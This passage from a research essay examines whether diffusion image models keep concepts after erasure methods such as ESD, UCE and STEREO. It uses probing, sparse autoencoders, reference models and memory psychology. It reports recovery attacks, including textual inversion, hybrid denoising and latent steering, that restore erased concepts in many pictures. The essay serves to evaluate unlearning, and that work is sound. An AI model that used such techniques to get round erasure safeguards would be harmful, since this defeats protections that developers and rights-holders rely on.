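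Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a related reason for insisting that a representation must be used. He imagines a simple device that moves along a workbench until it reaches a power source. One of its components varies with the device's position. If the bench is lit from one side, the same component also varies with the brightness at that position. Both correlations are real, but only the one with position directly explains how the device finds the power source. The correlation with brightness helps explain it only because brightness varies with position. Shea proposes that a component represents whatever condition directly helps explain how the system performs tasks that evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilised.

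Shea's account helps with image models, where any pattern that correlates with churches also correlates with grey stone, open sky and wedding captions. The pattern represents whichever of these explains how the denoiser came to predict noise well. Shea accepts that when two properties always occur together in a system's history, its content may be indeterminate between them. For example, a model whose training images showed churches only with crosses might have no separate representation of a church without one.

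If information counts as a representation only when the model uses it, it also matters which task the model uses it for. If the task is drawing a church when prompted, a model that fails to draw one has lost the representation by definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including any task in the criteria, because this makes claims about representation less general and less explanatory. For an image model, a reasonable compromise is the task it was trained on, predicting the noise in pictures of every kind. An altered model that ignores the word "church" may still use its information about churches to predict the noise in a half-noised photograph of one.

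*Representation in large language models* also rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. That may be right as a point about definitions, but misrepresentation is a useful idea here. The unedited model that drew Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape seems to have had a poor representation of Tokyo Tower, and without a notion of error it would be hard to say why this isn't a good representation of some other tower.

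A network can also use information about a concept and still fail to render it. ESD trains the denoiser to move away from churches when the prompt contains "church". Doing this reliably would seem to require something in the network that depends on what churches look like. But the model may instead have learned to ignore the word, which wouldn't require that. Lu and colleagues think that ESD moves the output for the erased word towards what the model draws with no prompt, which fits better with ignoring the word.

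### Elicitation, recognition and savings

Elicitation tests only a model's output. A model with a broken last layer fails this test because it draws nothing recognisable from any ordinary input, even if activity in its earlier layers is as informative about churches as before. Elicitation can also succeed when the input itself contains the church, even if the model has retained no representation of one.

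Recognising a concept often takes less detail than rendering it. A diffusion classifier recognises a picture by finding the label under which the model best predicts the added noise. Telling a church from a tench this way takes little more than telling a building from a fish, which a model could do long after it had lost the detail needed for a convincing picture. But a model that fails a recognition test may still retain the concept, just as people can fail to recognise words they are able to recall. In an experiment by Tulving, reported in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 pairs of words until they had recalled them perfectly twice, then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words. Tulving's explanation is that the first word of a pair could give better access to the memory than the second word itself did. Similarly, a diffusion classifier that uses the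 label "church" may fail on a model that still represents churches well but no longer connects that representation to the word.

Savings can overstate or understate what a model has retained. A model that has seen many castles but never a church will learn churches far faster than an untrained network, even though it never knew them. A model trained with ESD to steer away from churches might relearn them slowly even if it still represents them, because the new training must first undo the steering. The results of savings experiments therefore depend on the choice of comparison model.

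### Available and accessible

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in human memory. Someone who hears a list of words and can't repeat one of them may have lost the memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two cases.

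In one experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area listened to recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. The words were grouped into categories of one, two or four, and the recording gave each category's name before its words, such as "professions" before "engineer, lawyer". Half of the students in each class then received a booklet with blank lines, and the other half received one with the category names printed in it. The students did not know beforehand what the test would look like.

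Students given the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where the names raised recall by 19.8 words (126%), from roughly 16 to 35. Both halves of each class had the same treatment until they opened their booklets, so on average they must have had the same words in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called what is in memory *available*, and what a person can retrieve under particular conditions *accessible*. They concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible.

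The study also checked how much a category name might help a student guess. In published norms, people asked for examples of a category gave the words on these lists only about 5 to 8% of the time. A student who guessed once at each of the 32 or so words missing from the longest list would have gained about two words, far short of the 20 gained with the cues. This check matters as much as the main result because it shows that the cue did not supply the answer.

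The experiment carries over to image models quite well. The ordinary prompt is one cue, a rephrased prompt or an altered text vector is another, and the weights are the memory. In one respect, cues are easier to compare in models than in students, because an experimenter can give different inputs to exactly the same weights, and a failed attempt doesn't change them. But the students given category names still missed about 13 of the 48 words, and although recalling a word with a cue shows that it was available, those misses don't show whether the missing words were still in memory.

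The category names helped students recall words from more categories, but hardly changed how many words they recalled from each. On the lists with several words per category, students who recalled anything from a category recalled 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not they had seen the names. Similarly, if erasure has only cut off access to a concept, we might expect the right input to bring back images of churches about as good as the original ones. Degraded images would suggest that some of the concept had been lost.

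In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when prompted to show that knowledge (its performance). Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where it explains how fluent speakers can know the grammar of a long, nested sentence but still stumble over it because they run out of working memory.

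Firestone gives two contrasting examples. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers showed infants a puppet show, which requires no control over the hands, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they evidently expected objects to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which Firestone takes as evidence that chimpanzees really do lack the competence for language.

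In both cases the researchers worked around the suspected obstacle while still testing the same knowledge. Without such tests, the distinction between knowledge and performance could excuse any failure, because there is always another constraint to blame. Firestone notes that the distinction's precise theoretical status is still under debate, and it is harder to apply to image generators. A child's expectation that things fall is clearly separate from the skill of holding a toy, but a denoiser learned about churches only by learning to predict noise in pictures of them, so its knowledge of churches and its skill at drawing them may be largely the same. The distinction fits best when the failure can be traced to something outside that skill, such as how the text prompt reaches the denoiser.

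### From failure to loss

With these distinctions in place, the usual argument that erasure has succeeded looks like this:

1. Given prompts for a church, the altered model does not render one.
2. A model that still had a representation of churches would render one when given those prompts.
3. So the altered model has no representation of churches.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and good sampling can support premise 1, but premise 2 is weak. It assumes that whatever is available is accessible, which was plainly false of the students and is false of image models in at least some cases. The erasure method that altered only the text encoder left the denoiser's weights unchanged from when the model could still draw the Eiffel Tower.

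A defender can reply that premise 2 was never meant to be certain, and that failure is still evidence. How much evidence depends on the test. If $s$ is the chance that a test succeeds on a model that has the concept, and $f$ is the chance that it succeeds on one that lacks it, then a failure changes the odds of retention like this:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

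Suppose a test succeeds on 70% of models that have a concept and 5% of those that lack it. A failure then cuts the odds of retention to about a third of their previous value. But deliberate erasure is designed to block the ordinary prompt, so that prompt is unlikely to succeed even if the concept remains, and its failure is almost no evidence about retention. The same failure is stronger evidence when a model has lost the ability to render churches by accident, for instance through further training on portraits, because nobody was trying to block that prompt.

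The defender can also try many routes, as Nim's teachers did when they turned from speech to signing. Several failures are stronger evidence than one only if the tests don't share an obstacle. STEREO trains the model against inputs found by search, so searching for a text input should rarely recover an erased concept, and Lu and colleagues recovered erased concepts in only 6.3% of pictures this way. When they instead had the original model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model do the rest, the concept appeared in 21.2% of pictures. This doesn't prove retention, because the partly denoised picture already contained part of the concept, but it shows that resistance to one kind of test is weak evidence of resistance to another.

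### From recovery to retention

The opposite argument begins with a success:

1. Some input leads the altered model to render a church.
2. The input did not supply the information about churches that the picture shows.
3. Whatever the input did not supply must have come from the model's weights.
4. So the weights still hold a representation of churches.

Lu and colleagues provide the kind of evidence that premise 1 requires. They used textual inversion, which searches for a text input that makes a model reproduce example pictures of a concept. They call such tests "probes", but the tests measure recovery and don't use a classifier to read the network's activity. The erased concept reappeared in 71.2% of pictures from models edited with UCE, but in only 0.6% of pictures from models edited with gradient ascent. The unedited model's pictures scored about 78%, so the pictures recovered from the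 UCE models were nearly as recognisable as the originals, as one would expect if UCE had mainly cut off access to the concept.

One objection to premise 2 is that the example pictures could have put information about the concept into the input, as with the search for better starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the input vector for one word fragment has 768 numbers, which can hold much more information than the word "professions" gives a student. An advocate of retention can reply that the same kind of search found almost nothing in the gradient-ascent models, so the search alone evidently can't produce churches.

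This reply is good but incomplete, because gradient ascent also degrades pictures of unrelated concepts far more than UCE does, and a damaged model may be worse at turning any new input into a clean picture. The damage seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 71.2% and 0.6%, but the comparison would be more convincing with an undamaged model that had never learned the concept.

Even if premise 2 is true, the premises establish only that the weights contributed something to the picture. That could be a representation of churches, or it could be general knowledge of walls, roofs and windows that a suitable input has combined. The conclusion follows only if the weights' contribution was specific to churches, and recovering a church does not by itself establish that.

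### Four imaginary models

Four hypothetical models help show where the arguments go wrong. In the first, someone has scrambled the weights of the denoiser's last layer. In the second, the word "church" no longer reaches the denoiser, but everything else is intact. The third is an untrained network with random weights, given an input that a powerful search has optimised until the network produces a church. The fourth was trained on no images of churches but can assemble one from a description of its walls, tower and windows.

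| Model | Information | Use | Elicitation | Recognition | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled last layer | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| Disconnected word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not by the word | Yes |
| Random network with optimised input | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parts but no churches | Yes | Yes, about the parts | Yes | Yes, but not by the word | Yes |

A model's failure to render a concept doesn't show that it has lost its representation of that concept. Suppose the last layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser were scrambled, so that the model could no longer render churches. That layer has about 11,500 of the denoiser's roughly 860 million weights, so nearly everything the model learned would still be in place. Retraining the layer on pictures of fish and cars would probably bring back churches too, even though those pictures contain no information about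 churches.

Accounts of representation that require the information to be used have some difficulty with this model. By Harding's test, the network isn't using its information about churches, because its output is already garbage and removing the information can't make it worse. On Shea's account, the information could arguably still count as a representation, since a correlation can count because it explains how learning stabilised the system's behaviour in the past. Shea's account seems more useful for judging retention, since information is hardly lost if repairing a different part of the network would make it work again.

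The random network refutes the argument from recovery, because the church came entirely from the search. A probe would probably find information about churches in this network too, but only when the network was given pictures of churches, whose pixels already contained that information.

The hardest rows to distinguish are those for the model with the disconnected word, which has kept the concept, and the model that has learned only the parts, which never had it. Their entries are nearly the same, but the detail in their images might differ. If someone describes walls, a tower and pointed windows, the model that has learned only the parts should draw roughly that. The model with the disconnected word might add pews, gravestones or a clock on the tower, because its training associated those things with churches. This check works better for an individual object such as the Eiffel Tower, whose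 ironwork lattice a short description can't fully specify, than for a loose category such as church. Even then, an experimenter needs to know how much detail a model without the concept would have added.

### A model trained without the concept

The natural way to find out what general visual knowledge can do without the concept of a church is to train a reference model exactly as the original was trained, except with every church removed from the data. An altered model has lost the concept if no test finds more of it there than in the reference model.

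Suppose that a test gives a score $\tau$, such as the share of pictures in which a search recovers a church. One way to express the comparison is

$$R = \frac{\tau_{\text{altered}} - \tau_{\text{reference}}}{\tau_{\text{original}} - \tau_{\text{reference}}}$$

On this scale, 0 means the altered model does no better than the reference model, which never had the concept, and 1 means it does as well as the original. With invented scores of 78% for the original, 30% for the altered model and 20% for the reference, $R$ is 10/58, or about 0.17. The 30% alone would overstate retention, because the reference model achieves most of that score without ever having had the concept.

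$R$ can also be negative. A model trained without images of churches should still draw something church-like from a careful description. If the altered model can't, it isn't behaving like a model that never had the concept. Either it has lost more than the concept, or it is still steering away from churches.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, already treats a model never trained on that data as the gold standard. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) separates three conditions that people describe as forgetting. In the first, the model never knew something, or has forgotten it so exactly that the result is the same. In the second, it has forgotten imperfectly. In the third, it still knows but doesn't act on what it knows, and the paper's main example is a filter placed around an unchanged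 model. UCE is harder to classify because it changes the weights, as methods for imperfect forgetting do, but the recovery results suggest that much of its effect is closer to the third condition.

Retraining repeats the whole of the original training, and each concept needs its own reference model. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three styles, so a full set of references would require training thirteen models from scratch, and more to account for chance differences between training runs. Training one model without all thirteen concepts would take less computation, but that model would lack more general knowledge than a reference for a single concept should.

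Aslam and colleagues point out that Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion from scratch for version 2.0 after filtering unsafe images out of the data, though it kept the works of artists who had asked for their removal. They take this as evidence against the frequent suggestion in the unlearning literature that such retraining is largely infeasible. Version 2.0 would still be a poor scientific reference, because it also had a new text encoder, which could account for any difference from earlier versions. Researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model could make the comparison using a small one trained on a few hundred categories, but they wouldn't know whether the result holds for the large one.

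Even with enough money to train the reference model, it would be hard to decide what "without churches" means. Deleting every picture with "church" in its caption leaves pictures of cathedrals and chapels, as well as pictures captioned "our holiday in France" that have steeples in the background. Deleting those too removes much of what the model would have learned about stone towers and pointed windows, so it would lack more than the concept of a church. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses a text encoder that another company trained separately, on captions that surely mentioned churches. Even a denoiser that had never seen a church would therefore receive a vector for "church" close to those for similar buildings.

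A reference model trained without a concept is a more useful baseline for some concepts than for others. A tench looks so much like other fish in the carp family that a model trained without tench images might still draw a passable one from a short description. The reference model would then score nearly as high as the original, and the test could hardly distinguish retention from loss. Fewer things look like a parachute, so the reference model should score much lower than the original, making retention easier to detect. For Van Gogh's style, an experimenter would have to decide whether to remove posters and imitations along with the paintings, and that choice would affect the standard for calling the style lost.

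## Finding and altering a concept inside the network

An experimenter can also look for a lost concept in the network's activity, and the simplest tool for that is a linear probe. Suppose the question is whether a denoiser's activity distinguishes churches from other things. The experimenter gathers 1,000 photographs of churches and 1,000 of other subjects, encodes them, and mixes each with noise at a chosen step $t$. They run the denoiser once on each noisy array, with an empty prompt, and record the output of one layer, averaged over all positions in the picture. Each photograph now has a list of numbers $h$, which in the deepest layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 1,280 entries. The probe converts the list into a probability that the photograph shows a church:

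$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$, one for each entry of $h$, and its offset $b$, until $p$ is high for churches and low for everything else. The denoiser stays unchanged. The experimenter then tests the probe on new photographs and repeats the procedure at other layers and noise levels, because a concept may be easy to read at some and hard to read at others.

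Experimenters keep the probe this simple because a large classifier could learn to recognise churches by itself from any activity that preserves the picture. Its success would then be little evidence about the denoiser.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

Suppose the experimenter tests the probe on 200 new photographs, half of them churches, and it classifies 170 correctly, or 85%. That accuracy alone is weak evidence that the altered model still represents churches, because the same kind of probe might classify 160 correctly, or 80%, when trained on a denoiser of the same design with random weights. Guessing would get about 100 right, so the first probe beats guessing by 70 photographs, and the denoiser's training accounts for only about 10 of those. Even that 5-point difference may be luck, since its standard error is nearly 4 points if the two probes' mistakes are unrelated.

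A probe can detect churches well even from an untrained network's activations, because random weights still pass on much of the information in the pixels. A similar control trains the probe directly on the pixels, or on the noisy array $z_t$. If that probe does as well as one that uses the trained network's activations, the network has not made churches any easier to detect.

Hewitt and Liang introduced another control in 2019, for probes of language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. For pictures, an experimenter could take 40 kinds of scene, assign half of them at random to a meaningless group A, and test the probe on new pictures of the same scenes. The labels must be assigned by scene, because no probe could beat chance on new pictures if each picture were labelled separately at random. The network has no representation of group A, so a high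 score means that the probe is flexible enough to memorise which scenes are in the group. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one.

The choice of test photographs also matters. A probe trained on village churches in daylight may have learned to detect sky. Testing it on church interiors and churches at night, with castles and town halls among the non-church pictures, would expose this.

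### Reading the picture instead of the memory

A probe could pass all these tests and still not show that the model has stored anything about churches. The denoiser computes $h$ from the noisy picture $z_t$ and the text input $c$, and a computation cannot add information about its own inputs. If $Z$ again records whether the photograph shows a church, then at any fixed step

$$I(Z;h)\;\le\; I(Z;\,z_t,c)$$

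Any information the probe finds about whether this photograph shows a church was therefore already in the photograph or the prompt. The weights can make that information easier to read, for instance by combining thousands of faint cues into one direction that a linear probe can find. So the evidence for stored knowledge has to come from comparing how easily a probe can read the information in this network and in others.

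The right comparison is again with a reference model trained without churches. An untrained network is too weak a baseline, because an altered model that had lost the concept of a church but still represented towers and arched windows would easily outperform it.

Instead of using a photograph, the experimenter could probe the model while it draws from a prompt. At the first step the input is pure noise, so there is no picture for the probe to pick up, but it may be detecting only the word "church" in the prompt. At later steps the altered model is drawing something else, such as a living room, and a probe's failure to find a church may only reflect what is in that picture. Probing is more informative when the target is something that the prompt does not mention and that nobody can yet see in the noise.

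### Depth and foreground in a diffusion model

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) did this with the layout of a scene. Stable Diffusion 1.4 trains on flat pictures with no depth measurements, but the pictures it generates usually have a convincing foreground and background. They asked whether the denoiser represents that layout internally and uses it.

They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each, discarded corrupted and unsuitable ones, and kept 617, of which 246 served to train the probes and 371 to test them. Two existing vision models labelled the finished pictures. One marked which pixels belonged to the main object, and the other estimated the relative depth of every pixel. The probes then had to predict these labels from the output of a single self-attention layer at a single step, using the same few weights at every position. For the main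 object, the score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the labelled region $B$:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth, the score was the root mean squared error, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues ran the same probes on a denoiser with random weights, and on the autoencoder, the separate network that shrinks pictures to small arrays and enlarges them again:

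| Source of the activity | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The gap between the trained and random denoisers is far larger than in the 85% and 80% example. The probe could also outline the main object as early as the second step, when the partly denoised picture still looked like noise and the vision model that had supplied the labels found nothing in it. For a picture of a hotel room, the probe had the layout by step 5, but the depth model failed until step 11. By these early steps, the denoiser had already computed the layout, which was only implicit in the starting noise and the prompt that determine the final picture.

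To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues changed it. They took the outline $d'$ of the main object, shifted by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel picture, and repeatedly nudged the activity so that the probe would report the object in its new place:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L\bigl(\text{probe}(h),\,d'\bigr)}{\partial h}$$

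$L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the shifted outline, and $\eta$ sets the size of each nudge. This is a latent intervention, which directly changes a model's internal activity or conditioning to see how the output changes. The prompt, starting noise and weights stayed the same, and the intervention covered only the first five steps. In about 1,850 trials, the object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unaltered picture. A similar intervention on depth cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

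The experiment compared intervening with not intervening. A random change of the same size would have been a stricter control, though random changes seem unlikely to keep moving objects to the places the experimenters chose. The experiment meets Harding's condition that the network must use the information, at least for layout. But every model that draws scenes needs some representation of layout, so the result doesn't show what happens to one concept among thousands after someone erases it.

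### Sparse autoencoders before and after erasure

There is little evidence on whether image models retain internal representations of concepts they can no longer render. Xiang and colleagues report clusters of activity, and most of the other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. No published study seems to have trained the same linear probe on a model before and after erasure and compared the results with those from a model that never learned the concept.

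A sparse autoencoder works on the denoiser's activity much as Bohacek and colleagues' did on finished pictures, by rewriting $h$ with a few dictionary entries:

$$a = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,a + b_d$$

Each number in $a$ is the strength of one dictionary entry, or feature. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest, where $K$ is often 32. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The experimenter then finds the church features by checking which features respond to churches.

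A concept can be spread across many features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a dictionary with labels. Features are also better for detecting concepts than for changing them. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders located objects reliably, but that editing the features directly often pushed the network's activity outside its normal range and caused severe visual artefacts.

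Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compared features before and after erasure in SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that draws in one to four steps. They listed the 20 strongest features for prompts with the concept and for prompts without it, and measured what fraction of each list survived erasure. With $r_c$ for the first fraction and $r_{\neg c}$ for the second, their overlap score is

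$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

A score of 1 means that every leading feature for the concept has changed and every other one has stayed the same. UCE scored 0.53 for churches and 0.55 for parachutes, and Xiahou and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on either set of features. But a model would score 0.5 whether none of its features had changed or all of them had, so the score alone can't distinguish between these cases.

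ESD scored 0.75 for churches, which by the formula means at least half of the leading church features had changed. Yet a classifier still recognised a church in about 96% of the pictures the ESD model generated in four steps. Evidently, a model's features can change a good deal while it retains the concept and can still render it. A changed list of features after a successful erasure would therefore be poor evidence that the model had lost the concept.

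In a student report from the University of Toronto, *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ellement used ESD to erase "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the internal directions for different animals became more alike. The cosine between "cat" and "dog", which is 1 for identical directions, rose from 0.68 to 0.83. But the "before" figure came from a model that had already lost Van Gogh's style, and each model had its own dictionary. The dictionaries were also poor, since passing the model's activity through one turned a dog into blobs of fur, eyes and paws. These problems make the report more useful as a lead than as evidence. If the result holds up, it would suggest that erasure partly merges a concept with similar ones, which a test that only checks whether the concept is present could miss.

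The most careful study of this kind is by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, so that one dictionary could describe the activity of both the original and the altered model. Their prompts came in pairs that described the same scene with one word changed, such as "cat" to "dog". For each feature, $\mu$ is its average response to the cat prompts minus its average response to the dog prompts, and the persistence of the feature is

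$$R = \frac{\mu_{\text{altered}}}{\mu_{\text{original}}}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. A feature with an $R$ near 0 no longer responds to cats as it used to.

A low $R$ could mean that the edit weakened the features' response to cats, or that the altered model is drawing a scene without a cat, so after a few steps the features may have nothing to respond to. Shi and colleagues checked this for UCE by giving both models the same partly denoised arrays, taken from the original model's run. The features they had picked out stayed weak, with a median $R$ between 0.03 and 0.13 at the three places they examined, so the edit had weakened the response itself. However, when they ranked the features again under these matched conditions, only 8 of the original 30 made the list, so which features seemed to have lost their response to cats depended heavily on how they were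 measured.

Next they tested whether the altered model would still respond if they put the missing activity back. They added a fixed direction, built from the original model's responses, to the altered model's activity, and left its weights and prompts unchanged. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of pictures in which an automatic detector found the concept again, for three of the six erasure methods:

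| Concept | Original model | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 76% | 74% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 62% | 96% | 79% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 92% | 69% | 18% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The random control never exceeded 8% in these cases. But Shi and colleagues call the figures exploratory, because each is the better of two results and they chose some of their methods after seeing the test results. In a fresh test on UCE and cats, with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random control and 21 for the original model. Three people who judged a separate sample recognised the intended animal in 12 of 20 pictures, compared with 2 for the control and 18 for the original. A small trial on the newer model Flux, with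 a breed of dog as the concept, gave 11 of 48, compared with 8 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The added direction came from a model that could draw cats and itself carries the instruction to draw one, so its effect does not show that the altered model still represented cats. When Shi and colleagues applied such a direction to prompts for dogs, in a model from which ESD-x had erased cats, a detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for the random control.

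However, the direction is the same at every position in the picture and at every step, so it can't determine where the ears go. The altered model's own weights must arrange the parts of the animal. This is some evidence that those weights still hold what they need to draw cats, or at least furry animals. That is unsurprising for UCE, which changes only the cross-attention matrices. ESD-u changes the weights outside those matrices, and its results are mixed. Trucks often returned, while cats and fire hydrants mostly did not. The detector found bicycles every time, but repeated bicycle frames filled many of the pictures and displaced the person specified in the prompt.

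Partial failures were also common elsewhere. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and others had brushstrokes roughly like Van Gogh's but not the intended still life. The altered model may have lost the arrangement of the parts, or adding a direction uniformly may just be a crude way to produce it. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the altered models retained. To find out, someone would have to add the same direction to a reference model that had learned dogs and foxes but never cats.

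### Concepts that ordinary prompts cannot yet reach

An experimenter can get around this difficulty by saving copies of a model as it trains and applying the same intervention to each. If the intervention fails on the early copies and works on the later ones, its success must depend partly on what the model has learned in between. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, using small diffusion models and pictures of coloured circles.

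Each picture was 32 pixels square and showed one circle, red or blue and large or small, at a random position. The models trained on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The training set had no small blue circles, and the test was whether the models could draw one. The prompts gave the colour and size as numbers rather than words.

Park and colleagues track learning in what they call *concept space*, where each axis is one property of the picture. A classifier estimates the colour and size of the circles a model draws, and the averages give a point in this space. A model that draws large blue circles when asked for small blue ones is at the correct end of the colour axis and the wrong end of the size axis. Plotting the point over the course of training shows which property the model gets right first.

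The order depends on how much each property changes the picture. If a process $G$ turns the properties $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into a picture, the *concept signal* of property $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(u)}{\partial u_i}\right|$$

Park and colleagues could directly adjust the strength of a property's signal in the data. In one version, red was $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$ in amounts of red, green and blue light, and blue was $(0.1, 0.1, 0.9)$. In a weaker version, they were $(0.6, 0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.4, 0.6)$. The distance between the two colours falls from about 1.13 to 0.28, so switching colour changes each pixel of the circle a quarter as much. The models learned a property faster when its signal was stronger. This makes sense because a model that gets a highly visible property wrong makes larger errors in predicting the noise, which increases the training loss.

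When asked for the unseen small blue circle, a model at first drew something close to one of the kinds it had trained on. If colour had the stronger signal, it drew large blue circles, and if size did, it drew small red ones. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorization*. Then the path turned sharply and headed for the correct corner. They reproduced the shape with a simple equation in which the target of learning moves from the wrong corner $q$ to the right one $r$ around a time $t^*$:

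$$d(t) = q + \frac{r-q}{1+e^{-(t-t^*)}}$$

The curves match well, but the equation assumes the switch, so it describes the turn without explaining why it happens.

Their hypothesis was that at the turn the model could already combine colour with size, although the ordinary prompt did not yet bring this out. To test it they took saved copies from five training runs and asked each for small blue circles in three ways. One was the ordinary prompt. Another, *overprompting*, asked for a much stronger blue than the training pictures contained. The third was a latent intervention on $e$, the internal vector that the model computes from the prompt before passing it to the image layers:

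$$e' = e + \alpha\, e_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, e_{\text{large}}$$

Here $e_{\text{blue}}$ is the part of $e$ along the model's direction for blue, and $e_{\text{large}}$ is the part along its direction for large. The intervention strengthens one and weakens the other.

With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training updates, and others never did. Overprompting and the latent intervention failed until about 6,000 updates, when the path turned, and from then on they succeeded in all five runs. Stronger guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, also helped only after the turn.

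This is better evidence than most recovery tests provide, because the intervention used no pictures of small blue circles and no directions from another model. It also failed on the early copies, which had the same design and received the same treatment, so they serve as a negative control. So for part of training, these models could draw something that their ordinary prompts did not produce.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, since Park and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and reported the best of five colours for overprompting, but tested only one ordinary prompt. Picking the best of several settings can't turn a complete failure into success in every run, but it may have made the alternative methods appear to work somewhat earlier than they reliably did. The delay could also arise because the model responds to blue in small circles, but too weakly at first for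 the ordinary prompt to produce a circle that the classifier accepts. Stronger interventions would then succeed earlier without any separate hidden stage. Either way, the model has information that an ordinary prompt fails to bring out.

Park and colleagues think that the later stage of training mainly connects the prompt to abilities already present in the image layers. If so, a copy of the model from earlier in training should improve when it is given the finished model's prompt-processing layers. This happened in some runs, around the time the other methods began to work, but not in the rest. So reading the prompt and drawing the picture may be separate in only some models, even with data this simple.

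Gaps in captions can create the same kind of delay. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained the models on circles and triangles and removed the word "red" from some prompts for red triangles. As they removed it from more prompts, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and finally red ones, as if red were part of being a triangle. With half the labels missing, three of five runs still failed to produce blue triangles from ordinary prompts after 2,000 updates, but overprompting produced them in all five after about 1,000. They compare this to image generators that draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

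The results only partly carry over to photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on portraits of men with and without hats and of women without hats. Over two million updates, the model never reliably drew women with hats from ordinary prompts, but from about 500,000 updates onwards, a latent intervention raised the success rate.

These experiments are limited as evidence about lost concepts mainly because the models had not lost any. A small blue circle is also a new combination of properties the model had already learned, so this case is closer to the imaginary model that assembles a church from walls and a tower than to one that retains a representation of churches. Colour and size vary independently and have obvious directions, while "church" depends on shape, material and setting together and may have no single direction to strengthen. The experiments establish that a diffusion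 model can have an ability that its usual prompts don't reveal, but not how often this is true of a large model after erasure.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest later work is *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025), which used pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes to compare prompting with steering. Steering adds a fitted vector to the text input or to the middle layer of the denoiser. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts for that arrangement failed, but steering through the text input succeeded more than half the time. Unlike the directions in Park's experiment, these vectors were fitted to pictures of the target, so they could have supplied some of the information needed to draw it. They could not supply all of it, because average accuracy fell below 30% even with steering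 when the training captions named fewer than two of the four shape and colour properties.

Park and colleagues found that the hidden ability appeared at nearly the same point in every run, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a language model acquires an ability depends on its random initial weights. The steady timing may be peculiar to very simple data or to diffusion models. Intervening had a similar effect in the language models, where transplanting learned attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model produced the ability before it would have arisen by itself.

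## Recognising a concept without being able to draw it

Overprompting and latent interventions still require the model to draw something, whereas a recognition test uses an existing picture. An experimenter gives the altered model a photograph of a church and measures how well the model distinguishes it from a photograph of something else. If the model does this better than one that never learned about churches, it has kept some information about what they look like, even if it never draws one again.

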